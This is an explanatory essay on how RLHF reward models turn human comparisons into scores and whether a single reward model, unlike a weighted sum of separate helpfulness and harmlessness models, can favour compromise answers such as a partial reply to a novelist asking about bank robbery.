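# Whether reward models trained on human comparisons already encode non-linear trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness

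## What is a reward model, and what is claimed about its trade-offs?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a technique for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. After pretraining alone, a language model only continues text. For example, a large base model given the start of a sentence about who was president in 2006 completes it correctly, then continues with unrelated dates and fragments of web pages. Developers use RLHF, among other methods, to turn such a model into an assistant. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

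*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the technique, known as RLHF, into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a second network, the reward model, to those choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Training recipes have since expanded. Recent ones add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and some distil many specialist models into one. RLHF is still the main method for training style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

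For each prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over possible responses. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is a comparison: a person reads a prompt with two responses and picks one. Nobody gives a grade. To get from choices to numbers, developers usually assume that every response has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect it noisily. The standard version of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

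$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a person prefers response A to response B, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are their rewards, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Solving for the reward gap gives $r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, the logarithm of the odds. If 80% of people prefer A, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap is ln 4, about 1.39. The gap is zero for an even split and ln 9, about 2.20, if 90% prefer A. Adding 10 to both rewards changes no prediction, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the reward of another response to the same prompt.

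The reward model itself is usually a language model with a different output. Developers attach a small linear layer that turns the network's internal representation of the last token into a single number. They then adjust the whole network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$$

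Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 80 choose A. Equal scores give an average loss of 0.69. A gap of ln 4, about 1.39, in A's favour lowers the loss to its minimum of 0.50. A gap of 3 raises it to 0.65, because each of the 20 choices of B now has a loss of about 3. A network free to set this gap would therefore reproduce the 80%. Real datasets mostly hold one judgement per pair, so the network has to pool what it learns across similar pairs.

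Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic tested how well this works in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) by plotting their reward models' accuracy against the score gap. The accuracy of a model trained only on helpfulness judgements closely followed the logistic curve. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgements was slightly under-confident, meaning that people agreed with its ranking a little more often than its score gaps implied.

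### From the score to a policy

Developers do not simply tell the language model to maximise the reward. They maximise the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response, $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the starting model's and is zero when the two are the same. $\beta$ sets how strongly the formula penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and without a penalty the policy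 can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The best policy for this objective has an exact form, and the reason is short. At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another must gain nothing. That requires $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ to be the same for every response, and rearranging gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

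where ∝ means "is proportional to". A response's probability is thus its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. The formula is much older than chatbots. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory of the 2000s before concluding that research on language models largely rediscovered it.

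With β = 1, a reward gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response by 4. With β = 0.1, the same gap multiplies them by 4 to the tenth power, a little over a million. So when the penalty is weak, nearly all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward, unless the starting model made that response extremely unlikely. The trained model will then hardly ever produce a compromise that always scores second, although practical training only approximates the optimum this formula describes.

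Rafailov and colleagues also rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, which let them fit the policy directly to the comparisons without building a separate reward network. They proved that, under mild assumptions, a policy trained this way can in principle encode any preference pattern that a single Bradley–Terry reward model can express.

### Two criteria and two designs

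Developers most often ask people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues deliberately let their raters use their own intuition about what both words mean. Roughly, a helpful response does what the user needs, and a harmless one neither assists a harmful goal nor contains toxic language. The two often conflict. Training a model heavily to avoid harm leads it to give safe replies that miss what the person asked for, while training it heavily to help leads it to help with nearly anything.

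One of their examples of a harmful goal is planning a bank robbery. In a variation on this example, a user who claims to be writing a novel asks how a gang would rob a bank. The model could refuse, give a full answer with a workable plan that covers the alarms, or give a partial answer. The partial answer describes how such robberies tend to unfold and where they go wrong, but leaves out what a real robber would need. For illustration, let the (helpfulness, harmlessness) scores be (1, 0) for the full answer, (0, 1) for the refusal and (0.4, 0.4) for the partial answer.

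Developers can turn judgements on two criteria into one training signal in two main ways. They can pool all the comparisons, whichever criterion each rater applied, and train a single reward model on the lot. Bai and colleagues did this, although they had gathered the two kinds of judgement separately. Or they can train per-objective reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and join the outputs by a weighted sum:

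$$r = w\cdot\text{helpfulness}+(1-w)\cdot\text{harmlessness}$$

with $w$ fixed somewhere between 0 and 1.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) describes two weaknesses of the weighted sum. Simple averaging barely separates a response that is terrible on one criterion from a response that is slightly poor on all of them. It also keeps rewarding gains on a criterion that is already satisfactory while another is far below standard. A third weakness, the convex-hull limit, is the one at issue here. Some reasonable compromises never get the highest total, whatever the weight, and the novelist's partial answer is one of them given the scores above.

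The policy gets one number per response whether the design uses a single reward model or separate ones. The designs differ in how they compute that number, and so in which rankings of responses each can produce. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) points out that a weighted linear combination can always be rewritten as one reward function, so in theory it gains nothing over having just one. The paper's practical argument for separate models is that the parts are easier to specify than the whole.

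### The claim

The claim consists of two propositions:

1. A single reward model, trained end to end on human comparisons, can encode non-linear trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness.
2. The convex-hull limit binds only when developers train separate models and combine their scores linearly.

As an example of the first, suppose raters say only which response to the novelist is better overall. Four in five prefer the partial answer to the full answer, four in five prefer it to the refusal, and they split evenly between the full answer and the refusal. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the partial answer a reward ln 4 higher than the other two, which tie, whereas no weighted sum of the illustrative scores could rank it first. If the starting model found all three equally likely, the closed form gives the partial answer two thirds of the probability at β = 1 and eight ninths at β = 0.5.

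An earlier version of this reasoning appears in a discussion of multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent keeps a separate value for each of its goals. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert recommended this approach for AI safety in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, particularly with non-linear ways of combining the values. A commenter asked whether it was anything more than ordinary reinforcement learning with a complicated objective, since an agent could maximise the single function S(V), where V is the list of values and S is the rule that combines them. One of the three replied that their agent learned its values separately and then combined them when choosing an action. He said he would accept the commenter's description if the values were combined in the reward.

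That exchange supports the first proposition: one reward function can equal any combination of two scores, linear or non-linear. But it doesn't show whether training on comparisons will find the right combination. The same commenter pointed out that keeping the scores separate lets a person inspect each one and change how they are combined while the system is running, which a single function does not allow.

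A post on LessWrong, a forum with much informal writing on AI safety, also argues for one model over two. Its author borrows a distinction from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two values are incommensurable when no common scale measures both. Two options are incomparable when neither is better in the relevant respect and they are not equal in it either. Options can be comparable even when the values that bear on them are incommensurable. The author considers helpfulness and harmfulness incommensurable, and so sees no meaning in comparing a helpfulness of 3 with a harmfulness of 2. Yet if someone asks a chatbot how to build a bomb, refusing is plainly better for humanity than explaining. The author concludes that developers should ask raters which response is better for humanity and train one model on the answers, rather than train separate helpfulness and harmfulness models and trade their outputs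 against each other.

The Bradley–Terry model makes part of this complaint more precise. A helpfulness score is measured in the log-odds that a rater judging helpfulness picks one response over another, and a harmlessness score is measured in the corresponding log-odds for its own raters. Neither set of judgements fixes an exchange rate between the two units, so the designer sets it by choosing w. The post also predicts, without testing it in an experiment, that systems built this way will generalise badly to choices whose trade-offs the designers did not foresee, though it concedes that they currently do well on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

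The proposal also replaces two models with one, and two narrow questions to raters with one broad question. A developer who pools narrow judgements into a single reward model has made only the first change, but the philosophical argument depends mostly on the second.

A commenter on the post doubts that any major developer scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately and then combines the scores without regard to context. The commenter guesses that Anthropic fine-tunes on a mixture of specialised datasets, with some more holistic supervision, and that a model trained this way can generalise without keeping the same trade-off everywhere. The guess about the mixture is right for the 2022 system, since Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on both kinds of comparison. It is hard to check for newer systems because, as Lambert notes, the developers of the most complex models have not released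 full details of their training.

The reply goes further than the first proposition by claiming that trained models have probably learned non-linear trade-offs. The three-way example above more or less shows that a network flexible enough to fit the scores can encode such a trade-off. Whether a trained network does encode one depends on the network and the judgements it was fitted to. The raters in that example compared the responses overall. If each had judged only helpfulness or only harmlessness, none would have had occasion to say that the partial answer beats both alternatives, and it would be much less obvious how the fitted reward would rank it.

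## Why can a weighted sum of two scores miss a good compromise?

In the novelist example, let the (helpfulness, harmlessness) scores be (1, 0) for the full answer, (0, 1) for the refusal and (0.4, 0.4) for the partial answer. With weight w on helpfulness, the weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the partial answer never has the highest sum. It has the lowest when w is between 0.4 and 0.6, which is where a developer who valued the criteria about equally would set it.

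Two other rules, applied to the same scores, rank the partial answer first instead. Multiplying the two scores gives 0, 0 and 0.16, and taking the smaller of the two gives 0, 0 and 0.4. Under either rule, a zero on one criterion makes the overall score zero, however high the other score is.

### Which compromises a weighted sum misses

A response is Pareto-optimal if no available response is at least as good on both scores and better on one. All three answers to the novelist are Pareto-optimal. A sloppier partial answer with scores of (0.3, 0.4) would not be, since the original partial answer is more helpful and equally harmless. If both weights are positive, a weighted sum never selects a response that isn't Pareto-optimal, because the response that beats it also has a higher total. But some Pareto-optimal responses are never selected either, whatever the weights.

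Optimisation researchers call a Pareto-optimal point supported if it maximises a weighted sum for some choice of weights, and unsupported if no weights make it the maximiser (*ParetoChat*, 2026). The same paper traces the weighted-sum method to work by Zadeh in 1963. Definitions of the two terms vary in detail, but *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (2026) notes that the definitions all agree for combinatorial problems with two criteria.

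On a graph with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and w sets the tilt of that line. Maximising the sum means sliding the line up and to the right until it is about to leave the last available point. Whatever the tilt, that point is on the outer edge of the convex hull, which is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. For the novelist, the outer edge runs straight from the refusal to the full answer, passing through (0.5, 0.5), and the partial answer sits behind it, so no w can make it win. If the partial answer had scored (0.6, 0.6), it would stick out past that edge and win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

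A point "behind the edge" is not always inside the hull. *Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound by Scalarization-Based Information* (2023) places unsupported points in the interior of the hull, but this is not quite true with so few points, because the hull here is a triangle and the partial answer is its corner nearest the origin. *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) adds every point worse than an available one before drawing the hull, so the partial answer falls strictly inside.

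The same fact has a short algebraic proof. Suppose some average of responses A and B scores higher than response C on both criteria. Then the same average of A's and B's weighted sums is higher than C's weighted sum. An average can't exceed both of the numbers that went into it, so either A or B also has a higher weighted sum than C. This holds for every w, so C never has the highest weighted sum. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) states the condition for any number of criteria.

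*A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) notes that unsupported points may be the majority of the Pareto-optimal solutions in integer optimisation problems, and *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) adds that the number of unsupported points may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A chatbot's possible responses are also a discrete set, but that alone doesn't show that good partial answers tend to be unsupported. Whether a partial answer is unsupported depends on how much of each score it gives up.

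### Flipping a coin instead

A policy can achieve the average of A and B in that proof by flipping a fair coin to choose between the full answer and the refusal. Its expected scores are (0.5, 0.5), better on both criteria than the partial answer's (0.4, 0.4). So if policies can randomise, "always give the partial answer" is no longer Pareto-optimal, and a developer who cares only about average scores loses nothing by using a weighted sum that never selects it.

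*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that in reinforcement learning with several rewards, every Pareto-optimal stochastic policy maximises a weighted sum of the rewards for some positive weights. A stochastic policy may randomise its actions, while a deterministic one always takes the same action in the same situation. The result holds because the average scores that stochastic policies can reach form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. If some weights may be zero, weighted sums also reach every weakly Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that no other policy beats on all criteria at once.

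*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a short proof of the weak version. Suppose no other policy beats a given policy on both criteria. The points that are better on both form a quadrant with its corner at the given policy's scores, and no policy can reach that quadrant. Two convex sets that don't overlap can always be separated by a straight line, and the slope of the line between the quadrant and the set of reachable scores gives the weights. If the reachable set has a dent, there may be no such line, so the proof fails.

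Qiu and colleagues give a counterexample for deterministic policies, with one decision and four options that score (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.65, 0.3). The fourth option beats the third on both scores, and the first, second and fourth are Pareto-optimal. With weight w on the first score and 1 − w on the second, the weighted sums are w, 0.5, 0.2 + 0.4w and 0.3 + 0.35w. The second option has the highest sum when w is below 0.5, and the first does when w is above 0.5. The fourth never does, although it falls short by only 0.025 at w = 0.5. (The paper's closing line names the third option as the missed optimum, apparently by mistake.) A policy that takes the first option a third of the time and the second otherwise averages about (0.67, 0.33), which beats the fourth on both scores.

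Qiu and colleagues find weighted sums hard to steer even when policies are stochastic. In the novelist's case, every mixture of the full answer and the refusal has the same total at w = 0.5, so the weight doesn't determine which mixture is chosen. At w = 0.51, the best policy is to give the full answer every time. Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation instead, which takes the weighted shortfall from the best attainable score on each criterion and minimises the largest one. With suitable weights, this rule can select any Pareto-optimal policy, including deterministic ones. If the model had to give the novelist the same answer every time, equal weights under this rule would select the partial answer, which falls short by 0.6 on both criteria, while the full answer and the refusal each fall short by 0 on one and 1 on the other. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*,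 use a smoothed version of the rule on resource-allocation problems that they built to have dented sets of attainable scores.

The coin flip is a poor substitute for the partial answer because each user gets one answer, not an average. A robber who gets a refusal can ask again, and at even odds he has a 31/32 chance, about 97%, of getting the full plan at least once in five attempts. If the model always gives the partial answer, asking again doesn't get him the full plan. A novelist who gets a refusal is no better off because the model helped someone else. Using medical treatment as his example, Grand-Clément adds that randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to the people who have to carry it out.

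The argument for the coin flip is decent, but it holds only if the scores were measured with gambles. A harmlessness score of 0.4 would then mean that the partial answer is exactly as bad as a gamble with a 60% chance of the full answer and a 40% chance of the refusal, and the helpfulness score would have the corresponding meaning. A single coin flip would therefore do less expected harm and more expected good than the partial answer. Reward models learn from comparisons between single answers, so their scores are not guaranteed to have this meaning.

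The order of the steps matters too. If a developer multiplies the two scores of each response and then averages, the coin flip gets 0 and the partial answer gets 0.16. If the developer averages first and multiplies afterwards, the coin flip gets 0.25 and wins. RLHF averages a reward that each response has already received, so with a product as the reward it favours the partial answer. (Multiplying the averages would make the objective non-linear in the policy, which is a separate matter from how two scores combine.)

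### With the penalty switched on

Because actual training also penalises drift from the starting model, no response disappears completely. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the closed form gives these policies under the three rules:

| Rule | Full answer | Refusal | Partial answer | Average score on each criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 42% | 42% | 16% | 0.48 |
| Product | 14% | 14% | 71% | 0.43 |
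| Minimum | 2% | 2% | 96% | 0.40 |

The last column shows how much reliability lowers the average scores. A policy that mostly gives the partial answer does worse on both average helpfulness and average harmlessness than one that mostly gives one of the extremes.

No other weight would rescue the partial answer. Under a weighted sum its probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(w-0.4)/\beta}+e^{(0.6-w)/\beta}}$$

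which is largest at w = 0.5 and stays below one third, the share it started with, for every positive β. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.02 leaves it about 0.3% at best. So the convex-hull limit carries over to penalised training in a softer form: with equal starting probabilities, training on a weighted sum always makes the partial answer rarer than it was.

The equal-weight sum can make partial answers less frequent and still leave them common. If the starting model gave the partial answer 90% of the time and split the rest evenly between the full answer and the refusal, training with the sum at β = 0.1 would only bring it down to 77%. A developer whose starting model already tends to compromise might therefore see many partial answers after training and wrongly credit the reward for them. The penalty also reduces the steering problem. At β = 0.1, moving w from 0.5 to 0.55 shifts the odds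 of the full answer against the refusal from even to about 2.7 to 1, instead of entirely to the full answer.

### The limit depends on the scale

The partial answer's score of 0.4 depends on the scale we choose. If we take the square root of every score, the zeros and ones stay the same and 0.4 becomes 0.63. The responses keep their order on each criterion, so the same ones are Pareto-optimal. But the equal-weight sums are now 0.5, 0.5 and 0.63, and the partial answer has the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.37 and 0.63.

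This trick always works for a single prompt. For any Pareto-optimal response, we can stretch the helpfulness scale so that reaching that response's level adds a large bonus, and do the same for harmlessness. Only a response at least as good on both criteria gets both bonuses, and by the definition of Pareto-optimality, the only such responses are the chosen one and any that tie with it exactly. A response is therefore unsupported only relative to a particular family of rules. *Using Scalarizations for the Approximation of Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) defines a solution as supported relative to a family if it is optimal for at least one rule in that family.

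Ranking responses by the product of two positive scores, h and s, is the same as ranking them by the equal-weight sum of their logarithms, because log(hs) = log h + log s. A score of zero becomes minus infinity on the log scale, which in effect rules the response out. Contrasting a linear rule with a non-linear one is therefore a bit misleading without saying what scale the scores are on.

Training on comparisons fixes the gaps between scores, because each gap predicts the percentage of raters who will prefer one response to another. Taking square roots of the scores would make those predictions wrong. But a gap of ln 4 in helpfulness only means that four in five raters call the same response more helpful. It doesn't measure how much more helpful they find it. A trivial flaw that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a serious one that half of them overlook. There is no particular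 reason why sensible trade-offs between helpfulness and harm should be straight lines in these units.

Training does not fix the zero point of the scores, but the product and the minimum depend on it. Adding 10 to all three helpfulness scores raises every weighted sum by the same amount, so the ranking does not change. The products, however, become 0 for the full answer, 10 for the refusal and 4.16 for the partial answer. The refusal now wins under both the product and the minimum. Anyone applying such rules to trained reward models, including the rescaling methods that researchers have tested on language models, therefore has to choose a zero point first.

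### What no rescaling repairs

A developer normally has to use the same scales for every prompt, and some patterns of preference don't fit any pair of scales. Suppose people want a safe answer to be as helpful as possible, but would rather have a dangerous answer be vague than precise. Suppose also that the harmlessness score marks an answer only as safe or dangerous. Let f and g be any rescalings of helpfulness and harmlessness. A sum that matched these preferences would have to satisfy

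$$f(\text{precise})+g(\text{safe})>f(\text{vague})+g(\text{safe})$$

$$f(\text{vague})+g(\text{dangerous})>f(\text{precise})+g(\text{dangerous})$$

In each line g cancels, leaving f(precise) both greater than and less than f(vague), which is impossible. The product and the minimum fail here too, because on non-negative scores neither falls when helpfulness rises. The rule s + h(2s − 1) does work, where h is helpfulness and s is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a dangerous one. It equals 1 + h for a safe answer and −h for a dangerous one, so the two scores interact, with the effect of one depending on the level of the other.

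The economist Gérard Debreu (1960) and, independently, the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey (1964) developed the theory behind this, additive conjoint measurement. It gives conditions under which a ranking of things with two attributes agrees with a sum f + g. One is independence, which the dangerous answers above violate. It requires that the order of two levels of one attribute, or a tie between them, not depend on the level of the other. Another, double cancellation, rules out some rankings that satisfy independence but fit no such sum. Together with some technical conditions on how finely graded the attributes are, these two requirements guarantee that a suitable f and g exist.

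The minimum breaks independence in a quieter way. It never penalises a response for being more helpful or less harmful, but sometimes it gives no credit for the improvement. At a harmlessness of 0.2, responses with helpfulness scores of 0.3 and 0.9 tie, since the minimum is 0.2 for both. A sum that respected this tie would have to satisfy

$$f(0.3)+g(0.2)=f(0.9)+g(0.2)$$

Here g(0.2) cancels, so f(0.3) equals f(0.9), and the sum must also rank responses at (0.3, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.9) equally, but the minimum gives them 0.3 and 0.9. The minimum is therefore not a sum on any scale, unlike the product of positive scores, which is a sum on another scale.

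How often real judgements interact in this way depends on what the harmlessness score measures. If raters mark every answer about robbing banks as dangerous because of its topic, the vague and the precise version get the same score, and no choice of weights or scales will rank them properly. If raters instead judge how much damage an answer could do, the precise version scores lower and a plain weighted sum may be enough. Suppose the vague dangerous answer scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and the precise one scores 0.9 and 0. With a weight of 0.25 on helpfulness and 0.75 on harmlessness, the vague answer gets 0.275 and the precise one 0.225. Two safe answers with the same helpfulness scores and full marks for harmlessness get 0.8 and 0.975, so the precise one correctly ranks higher. The sum is still linear in the two scores. The harmlessness model captures the interaction,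 because its input is the whole text and it can give a lower score for the details that make a dangerous answer useful.

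## In what sense is a single reward model non-linear, and what can it still not express?

A reward model computes its number in two stages. The network first turns the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ into a long list of numbers, or features, written $\phi(x,y)$. A final layer then multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

$$r(x,y)=a_1\phi_1(x,y)+a_2\phi_2(x,y)+\dots$$

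The final layer is linear, like a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness, but many non-linear layers compute the features it combines. Training adjusts these features along with the coefficients, and no feature has to be a helpfulness or harmlessness score.

Suppose raters make overall judgments of the answers to the novelist. They prefer the partial answer to the full answer 80% of the time and to the refusal 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the partial answer's reward is higher than the full answer's by ln 4, about 1.39, and higher than the refusal's by ln(7/3), about 0.85. If we set the refusal's reward at zero, the partial answer gets 0.85 and the full answer gets −0.54.

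Two features are enough to produce these rewards. Let $\phi_1$ be 1 if the response discusses how robberies unfold and 0 otherwise, and let $\phi_2$ be 1 if it contains a workable plan and 0 otherwise. Then $0.85\phi_1-1.39\phi_2$ gives 0 for the refusal, 0.85 for the partial answer and −0.54 for the full answer. No weighted sum of the illustrative scores with $w$ between 0 and 1 ranks the partial answer first.

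The same construction works for longer lists of responses. With n responses and n features, the coefficients are the solution to n linear equations in n unknowns, which always exists if no response's features are a linear combination of the others'. A real network has a few thousand features in its last layer and scores far more responses than that, so adjusting the coefficients alone isn't enough. But training also changes the features, and a large enough network can assign any chosen rewards to any finite list of different texts, and so rank them in any order.

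A single reward model can also combine scores non-linearly, for example by taking their minimum. If its hidden layers compute a helpfulness score h and a harmlessness score s, one rectifier, a unit that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, can compute max(0, h − s). A linear last layer can then subtract this from h to get exactly the smaller of the two scores.

A single reward model can produce any ordering of responses, but it cannot match every set of comparisons. Because it gives each response one number, it cannot represent cycles, in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The percentages it predicts for some pairs also determine what it predicts for others. The 80% and 70% above imply that the refusal's reward is 0.54 higher than the full answer's, so the model predicts that 63% of raters prefer the refusal. If raters split evenly between those two, no set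 of rewards matches all three percentages, and training finds the closest fit.

### Which trade-off has the model learned?

The three fitted rewards say very little about how the model trades helpfulness against harmlessness. Each of these rules reproduces them, up to rounding:

$$r=-0.54h+6.64\,hs$$

$$r=-0.54h+2.66\min(h,s)$$

$$r=5.31-5.85h-5.31s$$

For a new response with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a harmlessness of 0.1, the rule with the product gives 0.11, slightly above the refusal, while the rule with the minimum gives −0.22, below the refusal. The last rule is linear but absurd, because it gives both criteria negative weights. A useless and fairly harmful answer that scores 0.2 on each would get 3.08, more than any other response. The rule still fits because a plane can pass through any three points that are not in a line. Only the requirement that neither weight be negative excludes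 it.

The model might not be using either criterion. If the refusal is one sentence long, the partial answer two paragraphs and the full answer three pages, a preference for medium-length responses would produce the same ordering. More comparisons would narrow the possibilities if they include cases where the rules disagree, which depends on what developers ask raters to judge. So a reward model's non-linearity in the response doesn't show that it has learned any particular trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. It doesn't even show that the reward is a function of the two scores, since responses with identical scores can get different rewards.

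Per-objective reward models are also non-linear in the response, since each is a neural network of the same kind, and a weighted sum of two such networks is still a complicated function of the text. If both networks could output anything, their weighted sum could equal any reward function. With equal weights and the illustrative helpfulness scores, the sum would match the fitted rewards if the harmlessness model output 0 for the refusal, 1.29 for the partial answer and −2.08 for the full answer. The harmlessness comparisons prevent this, because raters call the refusal the most harmless of the three. The convex-hull limit therefore comes from fitting each network to its own criterion and then adding the outputs, not from how flexible the networks are.

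The word "non-linear" has three meanings in this debate, and the two designs compare differently under each:

| Non-linear in | Meaning | Weighted sum of two reward models | Single reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| the response | The reward is a non-linear function of the text | Yes | Yes |
| the scores | The rule that combines helpfulness and harmlessness is non-linear | No | Possible, if the comparisons call for it |
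| the policy | The training objective is a non-linear function of the response probabilities | Only through the drift penalty | Only through the drift penalty |

The claim that a single reward model is not subject to the convex-hull limit depends on the middle row. People usually support it with the top row, which is true of both designs. The bottom row lists a limit that applies to both designs.

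### Why average reward cannot ask for 5%

Apart from the drift penalty, RLHF maximises the average reward over the policy's responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

This sum is linear in the probabilities, however complicated $r$ is as a function of text, so doubling a response's probability doubles its contribution. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, contrast this standard objective with others that are non-linear in the policy.

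Suppose a developer wants the model to be as helpful as possible while giving harmful answers at most 5% of the time. There is one prompt, and the model can only answer fully, which is helpful and harmful, or refuse, which is neither. If it answers fully with probability p, its average helpfulness and its rate of harmful answers are both p, so the best permitted policy has p = 0.05.

The natural way to turn this into a reward is help minus λ times harm, where λ is the price of a harmful answer. The full answer then gets 1 − λ, the refusal gets 0, and the average reward is

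$$p\,(1-\lambda)$$

The best policy always complies if λ is below 1 and never complies if λ is above 1. At exactly 1, every value of p gives the same average, so no value of λ makes 5% the single best choice.

With one prompt and two responses, any reward function, however complex, assigns only two numbers. If one is higher, the best policy always gives that response, and if they are equal, all policies earn the same expected reward. The same would be true of a single reward model trained on every comparison ever collected.

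Expected utility theory has the same limit. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's choices between gambles satisfy a few axioms, the person chooses as if maximising the average of some utility. One of these axioms, independence, requires that someone who prefers gamble P to gamble Q still prefers P when each gamble is mixed with the same third outcome in the same proportion. It follows that a mixture of two options can't be better than both of them. The developer in the example violates this rule by preferring a policy that complies 5% of the time to both always complying and always refusing.

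Complying at random 5% of the time is a strange goal for a single prompt, and a robber who is refused can ask again. A cap on harmful answers makes more sense across all of a chatbot's traffic, where the limitation of a fixed penalty is much milder. Suppose 100 equally common prompts have harmful full answers, with helpfulness running from 0.01 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01. A harm penalty of λ = 0.955 makes the model comply on exactly the five prompts with the most helpful answers, which is the best policy under a 5% cap. With many different prompts, a fixed penalty usually comes close to the best policy, and the all-or-nothing problem affects only prompts right at the cutoff.

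The developer still has to find the right penalty for harm, which depends on what users ask. If those five prompts become twice as common, the rate of harmful answers roughly doubles while the reward stays the same. Safe RLHF, a method that trains separate models for reward and harm, adjusts the penalty during training to keep average harm within a cap.

### What the drift penalty changes

The Kullback–Leibler penalty makes the objective non-linear in the policy, so mixtures can be optimal after all. If the starting model complies half the time, the best policy under the penalty complies with probability

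$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-1)/\beta}}$$

With β = 0.1, a penalty of 1.2 gives 12%, about 1.294 gives 5%, and 1.4 gives 1.8%. The developer can therefore pick a point on a smooth curve instead of being limited to always, never or indifferent.

But the 5% rate then depends on the reward, the penalty and the starting model together. With the same reward and β = 0.02, the model complies about once in 2.5 million attempts. With the original β and a starting model that complies 90% of the time, it complies 32% of the time. Anyone who reuses the reward model in another training run therefore gets a different rate. Because the penalty measures distance from the starting model, not harm, a developer can use it to reach a target rate only by adjusting how heavily the reward counts harm.

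### Adding a memory

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) studies tasks in which several rewards must each reach a threshold. It gives a simple example where no linear combination of the rewards leads to the desired policy, so standard methods for finding the right weights can fail. The paper's method adds the current weights to what the agent observes and keeps updating them while the agent runs. The paper proves that this procedure samples actions from the optimal policy.

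For the 5% cap, the agent could give the full answer when λ is below 1 and refuse otherwise. Each full answer would raise λ by 0.95 of a small step, and each refusal would lower it by 0.05 of that step. Offsetting one full answer would then take 19 refusals, so in the long run one response in 20 would be harmful. The agent's choices would involve no randomness, because changes in λ would produce the mixture of full answers and refusals.

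Other researchers keep a running record of the constraint in the state instead of using a penalty weight. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) compares two ways of turning that record into a reward. (A CMDP, or constrained Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a task with constraints.) An earlier method by Sootla and colleagues gives a reward of minus infinity once the agent has broken the constraint, aiming to satisfy it with probability one. The 2026 method adds a bounded term that depends on how each step changes the record, which makes it possible to bound both the violations and the lost reward.

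In either case, the agent needs information that a reward model for chatbots normally lacks. The reward model scores one response to one prompt, with no record of how many harmful answers other users got that day. A developer could add that count to the prompt, but then two novelists making the same request would get different answers depending on who asked first.

### Tasks that unfold over many steps

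*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version of the limit for agents that take many actions in sequence. It covers rewards that are scalar (a single number) and Markovian (dependent only on the current state and action). The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted. The paper defines a task as a ranking of all possible policies, and a reward function expresses the task if average return ranks the policies in the same way.

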